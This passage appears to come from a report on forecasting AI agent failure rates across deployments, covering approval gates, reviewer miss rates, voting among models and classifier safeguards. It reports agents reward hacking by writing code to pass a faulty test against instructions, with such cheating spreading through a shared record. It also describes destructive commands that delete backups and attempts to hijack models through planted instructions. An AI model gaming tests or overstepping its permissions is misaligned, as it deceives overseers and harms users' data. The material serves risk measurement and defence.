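Suppose the second firm also gives its agent 120,000 tasks a year but has no approval gate, so every wrong command runs. If its backups fail 5% of the time, as at the first firm, its expected permanent losses a year are:

120,000 × 0.0021 × 1 × 0.05 = 12.6

That is 42 times the first firm's 0.3. The mix of tasks accounts for a factor of 4.2 and the missing gate for a factor of 10.

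Suppose the second firm also gives its agent a storage management tool that can delete the volume holding both the database and its backups. The agent misuses the tool on one task in 20,000, which adds six permanent losses a year. The table compares three methods' predictions as the changes accumulate.

| Method | Half the tasks are maintenance | Also no approval gate | Also the storage tool |
|---|---|---|---|
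| First firm's overall loss rate | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| First firm's loss rate for each type of task | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Failure-path model with the known changes | 1.26 | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| True expected losses | 1.26 | 12.6 | 18.6 |

The overall loss rate could have predicted only the effect of doing more or fewer tasks of the same kind. Splitting it by task type would also account for the new mix of tasks, but the first firm would wait about four years on average for a single loss during maintenance. It sees 60 wrong commands a year, about 49 of them during maintenance, so it can measure the difference between task types much sooner by counting wrong commands instead of losses. Neither loss rate can predict the effect of removing the gate, because a record of losses does not include the 54 wrong commands a year that the reviewer stopped.

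The failure-path model accounts for the first two changes but not the storage tool. A short trial probably wouldn't reveal the problem either. If the agent misuses the tool once in 20,000 tasks on average, a trial of 3,000 tasks has an 86% chance of including no misuse. The firm would do better to list everything that each new tool and credential lets the agent do, and add any new failure paths to the model.

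The first column would also be too low if the new work made the reviewer less accurate. Maintenance normally involves destructive commands, so a second firm that kept the gate would send its reviewer roughly 60,000 requests a year instead of 12,000. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous request from a coding agent. About 17% caught it when it came early in a session, but only about 5% did when it came after 50 or more other requests. If the heavier workload doubled the reviewer's miss rate to 0.2, expected losses would be 2.52 a year instead of 1.26. The second firm therefore has to measure its own reviewer's miss rate, even if it copies the first firm's gate exactly.

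### Predicting how often a vote will fail

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. The researchers counted the failures of three AI models separately, then used a Bayesian network to predict how often a majority vote among them would fail.

The models had to read saved web pages from the European Chemicals Agency and list each substance's official hazard statements. Each model tried each of nine substances ten times. Server errors spoiled three of the 270 calls, leaving 267. The vote kept any statement that at least two models reported. Two of the substances had one hazard statement and seven had several. Tunctürk and colleagues assumed that 20% of real requests would involve substances with one statement and 80% would involve substances with several.

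No model failed on the substances with one statement. On the others, GPT-5-mini failed in none of 70 runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 7 of 69 and Qwen2.5-VL-3B in 30 of 70. If failures are independent, the two weaker models should both fail on the same request with probability:

7/69 × 30/70 = 0.043

Multiplying by the 80% share gives about 0.035. The full method also allows for a range of starting assumptions and a one-in-1,000 chance that the voting step itself fails.

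| System | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini alone | 0.0005–0.036 |
| Majority vote, predicted | 0.036–0.062 |
| Majority vote, measured | 0.012–0.050 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 0.082–0.126 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B alone | 0.339–0.377 |

The vote's predicted range overlaps its measured range, and the prediction is on the cautious side. Voting protected against the weakest model but was not clearly better than using the best model alone.

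This comparison only weakly supports the method. Tunctürk and colleagues call it a consistency check because the same runs produced both the prediction and the outcome. The measured range is based on a single failure in 90 votes. The ranges also leave out sampling error and are calculated as if ten runs on one substance were ten independent tests, although all of Gemini's failures came from one substance. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted each substance once, the predicted range widened to 0.048–0.407.

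The data provide little evidence about whether the models' failures share causes. If the two weaker models failed independently, both should have failed in about three runs, and there were no such runs. But Gemini failed on one of the seven harder substances and Qwen on three, so there was a 4 in 7 probability of no overlap by chance alone. If every Gemini failure had coincided with a Qwen failure, the vote would have failed on about 8% of requests, well above the predicted range.

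Tunctürk and colleagues tested the effect of a shared cause, but they defined it as a fraction of the best model's failures. That model, GPT-5-mini, hardly ever failed, so even the largest setting raised the top of the range only from 0.062 to 0.072. The test can't represent a weakness that the two weaker models share and the best one lacks, or show the effect of a mistake earlier in the process. If another agent fetched the wrong page, for example, all three models would read it and the vote would not help.

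The voting step can fail too. If it fails with probability v, and at least two models fail with probability q, the system's failure rate is:

v + (1 − v) × q

This can't fall below v, however good the models are. With v at 5%, the predicted range for the vote rises to 0.083–0.108, so the vote loses most of its advantage over Gemini alone.

The one failure that occurred followed a path missing from the Bayesian network. A server error removed Gemini from the vote, so the remaining two models had to agree, and one of them left out a hazard statement. If Gemini were unavailable for 10% of requests in another deployment, and Qwen failed as often as before, this path alone would cause failures on about 3.4% of requests. That would roughly double the vote's failure rate without any of the models getting worse.

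### Cheating that spreads between agents

A vote among models that answer separately still treats each model's failure rate as fixed. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that an agent's failure rate can depend heavily on what other agents have done. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests expected a wrong answer. An agent could honestly fail that test or report it, or it could cheat by writing code to pass it, for example by returning the wrong answer for that one input. The instructions forbade this kind of cheating.

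Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. The rate was 94% when a shared record showed that a teammate had cheated and the system had accepted the work, and 4% when the record contained only honest work.

An analyst who had tested only single agents would predict a 7% cheating rate for a team of any size. Vaid's figures allow a rough alternative estimate, assuming that each agent sees everyone's work from the previous round and then cheats at a rate of 94% if anyone cheated and 4% if no one did. The chance that at least one of n agents cheats in the first round is 1 − 0.93^n, or 25% for a team of four and 69% for a team of 16. The expected cheating rate in the second round is then 27% for the team of four and 66% for the team of 16.

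The wording of the team's instructions also caused cheating. In the first round of the team experiment, 33% of agents cheated although the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Of 68 agents working alone with that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams without it. Anyone comparing single agents with teams would have mistaken the effect of the wording for an effect of teamwork.

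A safeguard that catches a mistake may still let it spread. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Warnings worked better when they came early. Vaid planted one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents. Three rounds after the first agents saw the cheat, 30% of agents were cheating, compared with 12% in networks where honest agents posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while those without one cheated 2% of the time.

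These rates don't necessarily apply to other agents or tasks. Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and most began with a cheat that Vaid had planted. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. On a second problem in the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. A firm whose agents share code or notes should therefore test its own agents together. For example, it could plant a record of an agent bypassing the approval gate and count how many other agents copy it.

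### What to keep and what to measure again

The table lists what an analyst can usually keep after each kind of change. When several changes happen at once, as they often do, the analyst has to make all the relevant measurements.

| Change | What may still hold | What to measure again |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of tasks | Failure rates for each type of task | The new proportions, any new types of task, and the reviewer's performance |
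| Permissions | Rates for actions the agent could already take | Every new path, including any that avoids a safeguard |
| Safeguards | How often the agent makes a mistake, if it behaves the same way | What the new safeguard misses, and whether it fails together with others |
| Model version | Causes outside the model, such as backup faults | The agent's mistakes, and how well safeguards work with the new model |
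| Attackers | Rates of accidental failure | Success over repeated attempts by attackers who adapt |
| Scale | Rate per task, if agents work independently | Shared causes, spread between agents, and the reviewer's capacity |

**Permissions.** OpenAI's Codex has no network access by default, but users can allow it. OpenAI warns that this brings risks such as leaked credentials and instructions planted in web pages. An incident rate from customers who kept Codex offline would include no failures that depend on internet access, so reweighting the data couldn't estimate them. Removing a permission is easier to model, because the analyst can delete the failure paths that need it, provided the agent doesn't find another route.

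**Safeguards.** Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands overall, while an automated classifier caught 89% of the same commands. If the imaginary firm's reviewer were like those testers, its original 60 wrong commands a year would lead to about 2.6 permanent losses, compared with 0.33 with the classifier. Neither number is a reliable forecast for the firm, because the testers were not working on their own projects and Anthropic sells the product. The classifier missed 11% of these commands but 7% of a different set of attacks, and Anthropic warns against treating the 7% as the rate in real use.

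*Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) proposes measuring what a check achieves in a particular deployment by switching it on at random points during an agent's runs. If a firm sends only suspicious-looking work to its reviewer, reviewed tasks may fail more often than the rest, and review will look useless or harmful. Random assignment removes this bias. For destructive commands, the firm should run the experiment on a copy of its system.

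**Model version.** A safeguard that works well with one model may do little for the next. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplaces designed to provoke mistakes, with and without a policy on when to ask for the user's approval. The policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of bad outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, but cut GPT-6 Astra's only from 3.4% to 3.0%. Applying Sol's percentage reduction to Astra would have given an estimate of 1.4%, less than half the measured rate.

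Newer models are not always safer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives scores for avoiding accidental damage to users' data, where higher is better. GPT-5.5 scored 0.88, GPT-5.6 Sol 0.83 and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna 0.73. OpenAI had stopped relying on extra cautionary instructions, so the change of model may not account for the whole difference.

Comparing two model versions within one deployment can be more dependable. When OpenAI monitored its own staff's use of Sol, the increase in severe overreach from GPT-5.5 to Sol was about as large as its simulation of that work had predicted.

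The software and instructions around a model can matter as much as the model's version. Lin, Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Do Prompt-Side Agent Playbooks Transfer?*, studied playbooks, which are written procedures distilled from an agent's earlier runs. One playbook for web research hardly changed the number of tool calls in the setting that produced it. With another model and room for four times as much text, it raised the average from 10.4 to 24.7 calls per task, partly because the agent kept repeating searches. If each call carried the same risk, the failure rate per task would more than double. A firm that records both tasks and calls can tell whether a higher failure rate per task comes from more calls or from riskier ones.

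A weighted average is the wrong estimate when an attacker can choose which tasks to target. If a stranger can plant instructions in either routine or maintenance tasks, the firm should base its estimate on whichever is more vulnerable, however rare it is. Tests with a fixed set of attacks can also understate the risk. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack Claude models protected by Anthropic's classifier, and none succeeded. But it had refined the attacks against an older Claude model, and an attacker who practised on the current models might do better.

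If the first firm doubles its tasks and keeps the same mix, its expected losses double to 0.6 a year, provided the reviewer can keep up. The average rate across many firms does not show how many losses a single faulty update could cause at once.

Once the new deployment has its own record, the firm can use credibility weighting to combine that record with the estimate it brought in. For common events, a useful record builds up quickly. The second firm's agent does 10,000 tasks a month, so at the reweighted rate of 0.0021 the firm would expect 21 wrong commands in the first month. If the labels were misleading and the true rate were 0.00055, there would be only five or six.
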